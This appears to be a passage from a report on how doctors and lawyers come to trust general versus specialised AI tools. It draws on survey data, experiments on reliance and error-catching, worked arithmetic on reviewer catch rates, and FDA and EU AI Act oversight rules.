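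Trust can also differ between tasks within one system. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 undergraduates used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files and send emails, for five everyday tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
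| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out because the agent sent it without showing a preview. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the drop in trust to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else. Stakes alone can't explain the drop, since a mistake with the assignment could have lowered the student's grade. On the assignment, the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before acting.

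The students also thought the agent did worst on the email task, so lower trust may partly reflect worse performance. The researchers didn't measure the agent's accuracy on each task, so the study can't show whether differences in trust matched differences in accuracy. All 20 participants studied computer science at one university, used the same agent and did the tasks in the same order.

There is little evidence from longer periods of use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and suggests that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have drifted towards overreliance. Over the same period, about 70% considered using AI to be cheating in academic assessment, and the same share did not consider it cheating in professional work.

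### How professionals find out about errors

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside a laboratory can come late, have several possible causes or never come. They didn't study professionals, so applying their results to the three cases below is an inference.

| Error | When the user may find out | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Within seconds, if a test fails | No test covers the fault |
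| Misdiagnosis | Days to years later | The patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere |
| Misread precedent | When an opponent or judge reads the case | The dispute settles, or nobody reads the case |

A programmer's situation is closest to the experiments with feedback. Tests give him quick and usually unambiguous results, and he can run hundreds of them. But he learns only about the faults his tests cover, so his trust could become well calibrated on whether code runs and remain far too high on whether it is secure.

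A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may see the patient get better, because many illnesses pass without the right treatment. If the patient gets worse, the cause could be the diagnosis, the drug or the disease itself. A lawyer who misreads a precedent may hear about it within weeks if the other side checks the citation, but much legal advice never reaches a court. When she loses a case, she often can't tell whether misreading the precedent was the reason.

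If users count an answer as right until they learn otherwise, then:

*apparent accuracy = 1 − (error rate × share of errors that come to light)*

Experience can lead people to trust the worse tool more if its errors are harder to notice. In an invented example, a general model gets 15% of legal questions wrong, and a lawyer notices 60% of those errors because the model tends to invent cases that nobody can find. It appears to be 91% accurate. A specialised tool gets 18% wrong, but she notices only 10% of its errors because they involve real cases that don't support the claim. It appears to be about 98% accurate. As she kept using both, she would become more confident that the specialised tool was better.

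### Why easy questions mislead about hard ones

Even accurate feedback can mislead someone who generalises from the wrong questions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The AI had a different, fixed accuracy on each task, but people carried their expectations from one to the next. Someone who finished a task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next believing it was three to four points more accurate.

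People also adjusted their beliefs only about half as much as probability theory prescribes. At that rate, the user whose estimate of the tool's accuracy should have dropped from 90% to 64% after four errors would have lowered it only to 77%.

The same thing could happen within a single profession, where routine questions greatly outnumber difficult ones. Suppose a legal tool answers 98% of easy questions correctly and 70% of hard ones. If 90 of a lawyer's 100 questions are easy, she will see it get about 95 right. If she expects the same accuracy on the next hard question, she will overestimate the tool's accuracy by 25 percentage points. The accuracy of real tools does vary with difficulty. For example, the general models in Drozdov and colleagues' benchmark were less accurate when legal authorities conflicted.

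A professional's own knowledge also protects her least on hard questions. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated that when participants had been 90% confident in the answer the AI argued against, the AI was about 17 points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When participants had been 50% confident, the difference was about one point. A doctor who knows the standard dose of a common drug will probably notice if a tool gets it wrong. But she is more likely to ask about a rare drug interaction, where a false answer may sound as good as a true one. The errors she catches would then mostly be on questions where she hardly needed the tool.

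She may also misjudge which questions are hard for the tool. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes how AI researchers have long mistakenly assumed that the same tasks are easy for machines and people. An example comes from the fourth experiment, in which GPT-5 compared the smoothness of a billiard ball with that of an Earth shrunk to the same size. It argued for the correct answer but repeatedly got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong, once giving 0.15 millimetres instead of about 0.04. Someone who judged it by the rest of its argument would have had little reason to check the arithmetic.

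## Why do doctors and lawyers choose specialised tools?

Most participants in the experiments on trust were students or members of the public, whereas doctors and lawyers choose tools for their own work. American doctors are more likely to use OpenEvidence than ChatGPT, while American lawyers are more likely to use ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot than any single legal product. These patterns don't show which tools doctors and lawyers think are most accurate, because price, privacy rules and employers also influence the choice.

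### What doctors use

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* surveyed 1,692 American doctors. According to its summary, over 80% use AI at work, but that figure includes 9% who weren't sure which AI applications their practice offered. The share who had adopted at least one application was 72%, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. OpenEvidence and UpToDate are built for this task, but ChatGPT can do it too, and the association didn't report specialised and general tools separately.

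In a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service for doctors, 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026). *OpenEvidence Assessment* (Paragi, 2026) cites a survey of hospitalists, doctors who care for inpatients, at one academic centre. Two-thirds of them used AI and 52% used OpenEvidence, so more than three-quarters of the AI users used OpenEvidence.

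OpenEvidence's own figures are harder to interpret. The company told the *Times* that more than half of American physicians were regular users. It has also reported that more than 40% use it daily, but Paragi found no published definition of "daily use".

The *JAMA* study of 271 million questions used the platform's records instead of doctors' memories. Monthly users rose from 355 to more than 703,000 between January 2024 and June 2026, and 90% returned from one month to the next, according to the summary in *OpenEvidence*. Three of the study's authors work for the company, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses articles to it. The records don't show which other tools clinicians use.

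### What lawyers use

Bar associations have asked about specialised and general tools separately. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the Texas lawyers it surveyed used AI, up from 30% two years earlier. LawSites' *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025) describes an American Bar Association survey that asked which tools firms were using or considering. Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare* gives the results of the International Legal Technology Association's 2025 survey of nearly 600 firms. None of these associations sells AI tools. The table shows their figures alongside Offcall's.

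| Who answered | Specialised tools | General tools |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (Offcall) | OpenEvidence 45% | ChatGPT about 16% |
| Texas lawyers who use AI | Westlaw or CoCounsel 30% | ChatGPT 63% |
| Law firms using or considering AI (American Bar Association) | CoCounsel 26%, Lexis+ AI 24% | ChatGPT 52% |
| Law firms (International Legal Technology Association) | CoCounsel Core 36%, Westlaw's AI research tool 34%, Harvey 33%, Lexis+ AI 25% | Microsoft 365 Copilot 68%, public ChatGPT about 20% |

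A firm can count as using a product even if few of its lawyers open it. This may be one reason specialised tools look more popular in the last row than among individual Texas lawyers.

Many other surveys come from companies that sell to law firms, such as Clio, Thomson Reuters and 8am (North Carolina Bar Association, *By The Numbers*, 2026). 8am's survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals found that the share using general-purpose AI for work rose from 31% to 69% in a year, according to LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). The Texas bar found a similar rise in overall AI use, which makes 8am's figure easier to believe.

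Cost probably explains some of the difference between the professions. OpenEvidence is free to verified American clinicians, whereas Westlaw and Lexis charge for subscriptions. The American Bar Association's survey is consistent with this explanation. In it, 62% of lawyers working alone were using or considering ChatGPT, compared with 36% of firms with 100 or more lawyers, which can more easily afford a specialised product. But large firms also have staff who vet software, so the survey can't show how much of the gap is due to price.

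Lawyers who use ChatGPT don't necessarily think it is reliable. In the same survey, three-quarters of respondents had hesitated to adopt AI because of hallucinations, according to 2Civility, a website run by Illinois's commission on legal professionalism.

### A randomised study of 101 physicians

Wu and colleagues, who built the NOHARM benchmark, also tested whether AI improved doctors' plans for patients. They recruited 101 generalist physicians from academic and community practices across the United States. Each physician wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of three conditions. In one condition they could use only conventional resources, without AI. In another they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, a general model. In the third they could use any resource, including clinical AI products. Every physician worked under all three conditions, in varying order, so differences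 in skill between physicians couldn't favour any one condition.

The researchers scored the 606 plans with the same severity-weighted F1 measure they used for AI systems. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but still lower than leading models alone. No condition required a specialised tool, so the randomised comparison can't show whether OpenEvidence would have helped more than GPT-5.4.

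Physicians often didn't use the AI available to them. The rules allowed it in 404 cases, and physicians sent GPT-5.4 at least one message in 222 of them. They averaged 1.8 messages in those 222 cases, and sending more didn't predict a better plan.

The comparison between conditions therefore measures the effect of offering AI. If an unused tool has no effect, then:

*average effect of using AI = effect of offering it ÷ share who use it*

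If offering AI raised the average score by, say, three points and half the physicians used it, those who did would gain six points on average. Wu and colleagues also compared plans made with and without AI, and found a larger gap than the one between conditions. But physicians chose when to use AI, so something else about the cases where they used it may have contributed to the gap.

### Which tools the physicians chose

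OpenEvidence (2026) announced in a press release that when physicians could use anything, they used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their plans and all outside chatbots combined, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for 19.8%. The company called this result a "leading indicator of revealed preference and physician trust". Palmer reports that none of the physicians chose Doximity.

Physicians wrote 202 plans under this condition, and OpenEvidence led outside chatbots by only about 45 plans to 40, which could easily be chance. The figure for outside chatbots also appears to leave out the study's own GPT-5.4 window. Physicians must have used that window for at least 20 of these plans, because they used it in 222 cases and the GPT-5.4 condition had only 202. Including those plans might put general models ahead.

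Wu and colleagues then compared the quality of the plans by the resources each physician had used. Only some of the tools were linked to better plans than physicians produced without AI. They made this comparison after the fact, and physicians could use several resources for one plan, so a score can't be credited to a single tool.

The analysis adjusted for differences between physicians and between cases, which removes some obvious sources of bias, but it can't remove the effect of how much effort a physician put into a particular case. Suppose a tool is useless, and a physician opens it for 80% of cases when she has plenty of time and 20% when she is rushed. With or without the tool, her plans score 60 when she has time and 50 when she is rushed. If she is rushed for half her cases, her plans will average 58 with the tool and 52 without it, so the tool will appear to add six points.

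The randomised results support offering doctors AI, at least for writing plans, but the researchers provided GPT-5.4, a general model. To find out whether a specialised tool improves plans, researchers would have to assign some physicians to use it and others to use a general model on the same cases. AMBOSS, which makes one of the clinical tools in NOHARM, nevertheless argues in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that patient safety depends partly on whether a doctor uses such a tool at all.

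### Good advice that physicians left out

Wu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's suggestions in the 222 cases with what the physicians wrote. Physicians often left out suggestions that specialists had rated as appropriate. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's alone.

This is evidence of underreliance, unlike the experiments in which students followed an AI adviser too readily. Those students chose between two answers, whereas the physicians were making a plan and could improve it by adding something without giving up their own view.

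Not every omission shows distrust, since a physician may have skimmed a long reply or thought a step too obvious to write down. The comparison also doesn't show how well physicians separated good suggestions from bad ones, because it counts only appropriate actions that one side included and the other left out. It therefore can't distinguish a physician who ignored both good and dangerous suggestions from one who ignored only the good ones.

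The score also doesn't account for the expense of adding every recommendation, because the specialists who rated the actions considered only medical harm to the patient. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to general models, told Spichak that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources". Some of what NOHARM counts as underreliance may be doctors declining to order tests of little value.

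The physicians might have accepted more advice from a tool with a medical name, but the study didn't vary the label.

### Reasons other than accuracy

When two tools give similar answers, a doctor may choose between them based on other features. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians used their own questions to compare the company's tool with others. In 67% of the 1,315 comparisons, they rated their preferred answer "nearly the same" as the other or only a "bit better". Doximity collected the data and reported that its tool won more often, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how similar the answers were.

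Privacy is one such feature. In the American Medical Association's survey, 71% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools that their institution hadn't provided, compared with 42% for tools it had provided. This protection depends more on a contract than on specialisation. Paragi advises doctors not to enter identifiable patient information into OpenEvidence unless their hospital has a signed agreement covering it, and a free individual account may not have one. Hospitals can get similar protection for chatbots built on general models. Law360 Pulse's *AI Survey* lists client confidentiality among lawyers' concerns.

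Specialised tools can also search material that a general chatbot may be unable to read. According to Paragi, OpenEvidence licenses the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *JAMA* journals, as well as cancer treatment guidelines. Selanikio told Spichak that he liked OpenEvidence's references and its layout, which is designed for clinicians. The references seem to exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 of the tool's citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but they didn't test whether the sources supported the answers.

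Sometimes the employer largely makes the choice. OneOncology, a network of cancer practices, has put OpenEvidence inside the software its doctors already use, according to AJMC's *OneOncology Partners With OpenEvidence to Give Physicians Access Within Clinical Workflows* (2026). A doctor there may use it because it is already on her screen. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* reports that at the law firm BCLP, the time needed to vet tools, train staff and set rules has slowed adoption more than any reluctance among its lawyers.

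Liability worries doctors too. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, 31% put clear rules on liability first, and that option had the best average rank. Doximity's chief executive, Jeff Tangney, told Palmer that doctors ask whether a tool is "putting me and my license at risk". A specialised tool doesn't necessarily reduce that risk. The lawyer in *Farris* had used CoCounsel, and the court still held him responsible for checking its output.

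Doctors say evidence matters most. In the association's survey, 88% thought it important that a trusted organisation validate a tool's safety and effectiveness, while 44% thought the same about physicians they knew using it. Yet OpenEvidence had reached 703,000 monthly users by June 2026, when the first of that summer's three head-to-head studies appeared. "I don't see the benchmarks really playing a role among doctors," its founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer. He has an interest in playing down tests his company might lose, but the timing of OpenEvidence's growth supports his claim.

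### When a sensible preference becomes misplaced trust

A doctor can prefer a tool for any of these reasons and still judge its accuracy correctly, because reliability is only part of what makes a tool useful. She isn't miscalibrated if she knows that a specialised tool is slightly less accurate than a general model but chooses it because she can check its answers faster.

Her choice may even lead to fewer mistakes:

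*errors that remain = error rate × (1 − share of answers checked × share of errors that checking catches)*

Suppose a general model is wrong 10% of the time and a specialised tool 13%. A doctor or lawyer has time to check half of the general model's answers, but all of the specialised tool's, because the specialised tool links to its sources. If checking catches 80% of errors, 6% of the general model's answers will still mislead them, compared with 2.6% of the specialised tool's.

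The advantage disappears if she finds the links so reassuring that she stops opening them, because the error rate then stays at 13%. In this example, she has to check about two-thirds of the specialised tool's answers to make it as safe as the general model.

Each of the reasons for choosing a tool can lead to a similar mistake if the user treats it as evidence of something else.

| Reason for choosing the tool | Mistaken belief |
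|---|---|
| It has a privacy agreement with the hospital | Its answers are safe as well as its data handling |
| It searches licensed journals | It interprets them correctly |
| It links to real sources | The sources support the answer |
| It opens inside the clinic's software | It has considered the patient's whole record |
| The employer approved it | The employer tested it on this kind of question |

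Companies sometimes encourage the last of these beliefs. Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, cites as part of the evidence that Doximity's AI tools have earned physicians' trust the fact that more than 150 health systems have reviewed and approved them. Approval is some evidence of quality if a hospital tested the tools' answers, but much weaker evidence if it reviewed only security and privacy, as New York's courts do when they approve a product.

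### One tool for look-ups, another for hard cases

Some doctors trust different tools for different tasks, which Lee and See would call functional specificity. Adam Rodman, a physician and one of NOHARM's senior authors, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for "a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose". For a tricky case that needs a second opinion, he turns to a general model.

Rodman's choice for look-ups is easy to defend, because he can compare a dose with the cited source in seconds. The evidence on hard cases is mixed. Clinical tools beat general models on NOHARM's specialist consultations, but ChatGPT's plans for breast cancer patients beat OpenEvidence's in Freudenberg and colleagues' test. Rodman may be right about the cases he sees, but a doctor without his experience would have little basis for copying his rule.

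Further evidence suggests that doctors use OpenEvidence more to confirm a plan than to find one. Paragi describes a study of trainee doctors' cases at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts, in which four physicians rated the tool's answers on a four-point scale. They gave the answers 3.75 for relevance, but only 1.95 for their effect on the clinical decision. A tool used this way has fewer chances to mislead doctors or catch their mistakes.

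OpenEvidence told Palmer that doctors typically begin with questions they can already answer, use the results to judge how far to trust the tool, and then ask about other topics. Nadler argues that their training lets them assess its accuracy. A cardiologist can sensibly test the tool this way on heart failure, but correct answers there are weak evidence that it will be right about a rash. In the *JAMA* study, between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions, depending on their specialty, fell outside their own field.

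## What does misplaced trust mean for the oversight of deployed tools?

Hospitals and law firms that use AI usually depend on a person to catch its mistakes. A doctor reads a suggested plan before signing it, and a lawyer checks a draft before filing it. But people who trust a tool tend to check it less. If a hospital replaces a general model with a more accurate specialised tool, it could act on more wrong answers than before because its doctors catch fewer of them.

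### How a more accurate tool can do more harm

In a hypothetical example, a general model and a specialised tool each answer 1,000 questions. Reviewers are wary of the general model and catch 60% of its errors. They trust the specialised tool and catch only 20% of its errors.

| | General model | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 60 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 12 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 48 |

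The general formula is:

*errors that get through = answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

The specialised tool makes 40 fewer errors, but eight more of them get through. For it to be the safer choice, reviewers would have to catch more than a third of its errors:

*60 × (1 − catch rate) = 40, so catch rate = 1/3*

If the specialised tool made fewer than 40 errors, it would be safer even if nobody checked its answers at all.

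The catch rate depends on what share of answers reviewers check and what share of the errors in those answers they find. If reviewers find 80% of the errors in the answers they check, one who catches 60% of all errors is checking three answers in four, and one who catches 20% is checking one in four. The second reviewer would have to check about 42% of the specialised tool's answers to reach the break-even catch rate of a third.

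Reviewers can have a low catch rate without trusting a tool too much, because they may check every answer and still miss errors that are hard to see, such as a real case cited for a claim it doesn't support. Telling them to be more suspicious would do little, but more time or better access to the sources might help.

Nobody knows whether specialised tools lower catch rates as much as in this example, since no published experiment appears to have tested whether a specialist label makes people miss more errors.

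### The cost of rejecting good answers

A reviewer could stop every error by rejecting every answer, but then the tool would be useless. Wary reviewers may also reject more right answers. Suppose they wrongly reject 10% of the general model's 900 right answers, or 90, and 5% of the specialised tool's 940, or 47. If an error that gets through costs *k* times as much as a needless rejection, the total costs are:

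*general model: 40k + 90*

*specialised tool: 48k + 47*

The general model is the better choice only if *k* is greater than about 5.4. For a drug dose, *k* would be far higher, because an error could kill someone and a needless rejection might waste a few minutes. For the wording of a routine letter, *k* could easily be lower.

Rejecting a good recommendation can also be dangerous. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and a doctor who wrongly dismisses a recommended test makes the same kind of error. If a needless rejection did as much harm as accepting a bad recommendation, *k* would be 1, and the specialised tool would be the better choice despite its trusting reviewers.

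Measures that make people more suspicious can backfire. *When Should I Trust This?* cites research in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

### Confidence labels and source icons

Designers have tried adding factuality indicators, such as a confidence score or a list of sources, to help users decide which answers to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren et al.) tested several such indicators in June 2025 on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly.

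Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. It explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer, for example, recommended starting at 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100. The answer came with a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed, or none of these. The researchers varied the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right.

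Participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw some indication of confidence rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.62. The stated confidence affected their ratings as much as correctness did, with scores of 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low, even though it was uninformative.

These effects didn't depend detectably on each other, so they can be added to estimate what a better indicator would do. If every right answer had a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the difference in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers would double to about 0.3 points. A reliable indicator might therefore help a little, but wrong answers would still score about 3.5, above the middle of the scale. If the labels were always reversed, the difference would disappear, and people could lose what little ability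 they had to spot errors.

No indicator raised trust significantly compared with showing none. Participants were also more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, but not detectably better at judging which were correct, so their extra scepticism applied to good and bad medical advice alike.

After participants learned whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer had a significant effect on trust. Correctness was now by far the strongest influence, as in other experiments where people got feedback. Trust also fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Users might eventually learn to ignore an overconfident tool, but only if somebody tells them about its mistakes.

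The experiment is a limited test of source lists because participants saw a picture of an answer and couldn't open the sources to compare them with the text. Most of the evidence that sources help comes from people who did open them.

Interviews with eight AI users suggest another reason confidence scores may not work as intended. Some thought "85% confident" meant an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." If a hospital reviewer thought the same, a score designed to direct her attention would lead her to check less.

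### A disclaimer that made little difference

Most chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. An experiment in Germany in October 2023 tested a stronger warning. Researchers showed 508 adults a conversation in which a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of the adults had first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality.

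The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for an effect that mattered. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were much more closely related to all three ratings than the warning was.

The result was just as weak without the roughly 55% of participants who failed a question about what they had read about the data sources. The warning may have been too general, since it gave people no reason to doubt any particular statement. ChatAI's answers were accurate, so any loss of trust would have been in good advice, and the experiment can't show whether a warning would help people catch errors.

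### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did instead of asking how much they trusted an answer. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and half its answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a web search button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

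Most participants either opened a website other than an AI tool for all six questions (82 people) or never opened one (63 people). Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked elsewhere.

Trust in chatbots was a much better predictor. By a rough estimate from Yazan and colleagues' statistical model, someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average would open other websites for a little over a third of the questions, while someone one standard deviation below average would do so for about three-quarters. If checking found 80% of errors, the first person would catch about 30% of all errors and the second about 60%. In the worked example, catching 30% would let 42 of the specialised tool's errors through, still slightly more than the general model's 40.

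The study compared people with different levels of trust, not different tools, so it doesn't show that buying a specialised tool would make a careful reviewer careless. Participants also reported their trust after the task. Those who checked may have found errors and trusted the tool less as a result, which would make trust appear to affect checking more than it does.

Checking did not necessarily help either. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, although those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflicted or gave partly correct answers, so an ordinary search could easily confirm the chatbot's mistake. An 80% success rate would have been far too optimistic for these questions, but it may be more realistic for a drug dose with an authoritative source.

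Trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because half its answers were wrong, the two effects roughly cancelled out. With a tool that is right 94% of the time, like the specialised tool in the example, users who trusted it more would probably do better overall but miss more of its errors. A hospital that measured only the average quality of decisions might therefore conclude that more trust was safe.

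Participants agreed with wrong answers more often if their chatbot had a warm tone and used emojis than if it was neutral. But warmth didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of their final answers. In the same researchers' flood-barrier experiment, warmth alone had made an assistant less persuasive, so the effect of warmth on reliance remains unclear.

People's own accounts suggest much more checking. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. The survey asked about everyday use, including checks that a browser wouldn't record, such as asking a friend. Even so, an employer would get a better measure of how much its staff check from logs than from a questionnaire.

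### Testing the tool before and after buying it

Independent testing is the best-supported measure an organisation can take, at least for finding out how accurate a tool is. The 2024 test of legal products, for example, showed that they fell well short of their advertised accuracy. There is much less evidence that organisations which test tools before buying them make fewer mistakes afterwards.

A single firm or hospital would struggle to compare two tools' error rates precisely. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 6% from one of 10%, it would need to grade about 720 answers from each tool. Asking both tools the same questions could reduce that number, but someone would still have to grade hundreds of legal or medical answers by hand. Several firms or hospitals could share the work and publish the results.

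A shared test can't replace local validation, in which an organisation tests a tool on its own cases. The evidence for this is strongest for sepsis alerts, where hospitals using the same model needed very different thresholds. Clinical chatbots may also do better in some countries than in others, so a hospital in Nairobi would learn more by testing a chatbot on 100 questions from its own doctors than on another American exam.

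These results go out of date when a vendor updates its product, and a newer model can hallucinate more than an older one. An organisation can keep a private set of test questions and rerun it after each update. With 200 questions, the test would usually detect a rise in the error rate from 6% to 15% but would probably miss a rise from 6% to 8%, so a gradual decline could go unnoticed.

Regulators can also act against misleading claims, as they did with Workado and Tesla. Both cases changed what a company advertised, but neither included a measurement of whether customers came to trust the product less. Withdrawing a claim may not undo its effect on people who have already read it.

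### Testing the reviewers

To calculate how many of a tool's errors get through, an organisation needs to know how often the tool is wrong and how often reviewers catch its errors. It can measure the catch rate by planting errors in the tool's answers and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A hospital using this method would have to make sure that nobody acted on a planted error.

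Measuring the catch rate is slow without planted errors. If a tool is wrong 6% of the time, an organisation would have to verify more than 800 answers to find 50 errors. With 50 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate of 20% to within about 11 percentage points. About 25 planted errors per tool would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 20% from one of 60%.

An organisation can test the oversight of two tools by planting errors in their answers and comparing how often reviewers catch them. If the planted errors are identical, any difference in catch rates comes from how reviewers treat the tools, including how much they trust them. Planting errors typical of each tool gives a better guide to how many would get through in practice, because the results also reflect how hard those errors are to see. An organisation that ran both tests could tell whether to work on its reviewers'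 trust or on making errors easier to find.

Researchers have already used planted errors to measure reliance, as Kim and colleagues did with Theta's wrong answers. Denecke and Gabarron's participants accepted plausible errors more often than obvious ones, so an organisation that planted only obvious errors would overestimate how well its staff catch mistakes. These experiments show that planting errors can measure how often people catch them, but not that it makes doctors or lawyers better reviewers.

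An organisation that knows both rates can work out how much checking it needs. If checking finds 80% of errors, then:

*share of answers to check = (1 − acceptable error rate ÷ tool's error rate) ÷ 0.8*

To let through no more than 4% of answers with errors, reviewers would have to check 75% of the general model's answers and 42% of the specialised tool's. The specialised tool would save them a lot of work at the same level of safety, as long as they still checked 42% of its answers.

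Reviewers can catch more errors by choosing which answers to check. Suppose a legal tool is wrong on 2% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and 90 of every 100 questions are easy. It will make an average of 4.8 errors per 100 questions, three of them on the ten hard questions. If reviewers spot 80% of the errors in the answers they check, checking all ten hard answers would catch half of all the errors, while checking ten answers at random would catch about 8%. This works only if someone can recognise a hard question beforehand.

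The American Bar Association expects the amount of checking to depend on the tool and the task, but leaves lawyers to judge how much is appropriate. Yazan and colleagues' results are a reason to assign checks instead. In a firm where half the lawyers check everything and half check nothing, the average checking rate would be 50%, above the 42% target. But with the specialised tool, 6% of the answers used by lawyers who never check would contain errors, compared with 1.2% for those who check everything. This argument rests on arithmetic and a small experiment, and neither shows that a checking rule would work in a busy firm.

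### What FDA guidance expects of doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. The guidance explains which software legally counts as a medical device. It is nonbinding, though the criteria come from a statute.

Software escapes the definition if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from an electrocardiogram.
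- It works from medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
- It gives health professionals recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables them to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA takes automation bias into account in its independent-review criterion. It warns that this bias can lead doctors to follow bad advice, or to miss something because the system didn't prompt them. The agency considers the risk greater in urgent situations, when doctors have too little time to weigh other information.

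Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the criterion and still counts as a device. For example, a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from smoking status, blood pressure and similar data can avoid regulation as a device, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alert would be a device, while a tool that helps a doctor look up treatment guidelines might not be.

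According to the National Law Review, the FDA's 2026 revision removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the criterion about supporting a professional's judgement. The agency now considers time pressure and the level of automation when it decides whether a professional can review a recommendation independently. The old language remains in at least one place, possibly by mistake.

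The FDA also relaxed its approach to software that gives only one recommendation. It doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of its examples, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will decide when only one option is appropriate. A single recommendation may encourage automation bias, because the doctor has no alternative on the screen to compare it with.

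To help doctors judge recommendations, the FDA wants makers to describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, including the patients in their data and the results of any clinical studies. It also wants the software to point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The agency warns against information overload and advises makers to put the details most relevant to the decision first.

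All of this lets a doctor check a recommendation, but the criterion doesn't require evidence that she does. The legal test is whether the maker intends the software to enable independent review. A clinical tool that cites a guideline under every answer could meet the criterion even if most doctors never opened one. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. If those tests included planted errors, they could also measure how many of the errors doctors catch.

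The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device, so the agency doesn't depend on a patient's judgement in the same way.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (which the Act calls automation bias), interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

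Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also cover circumstances that could affect accuracy. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor how it works and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

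None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
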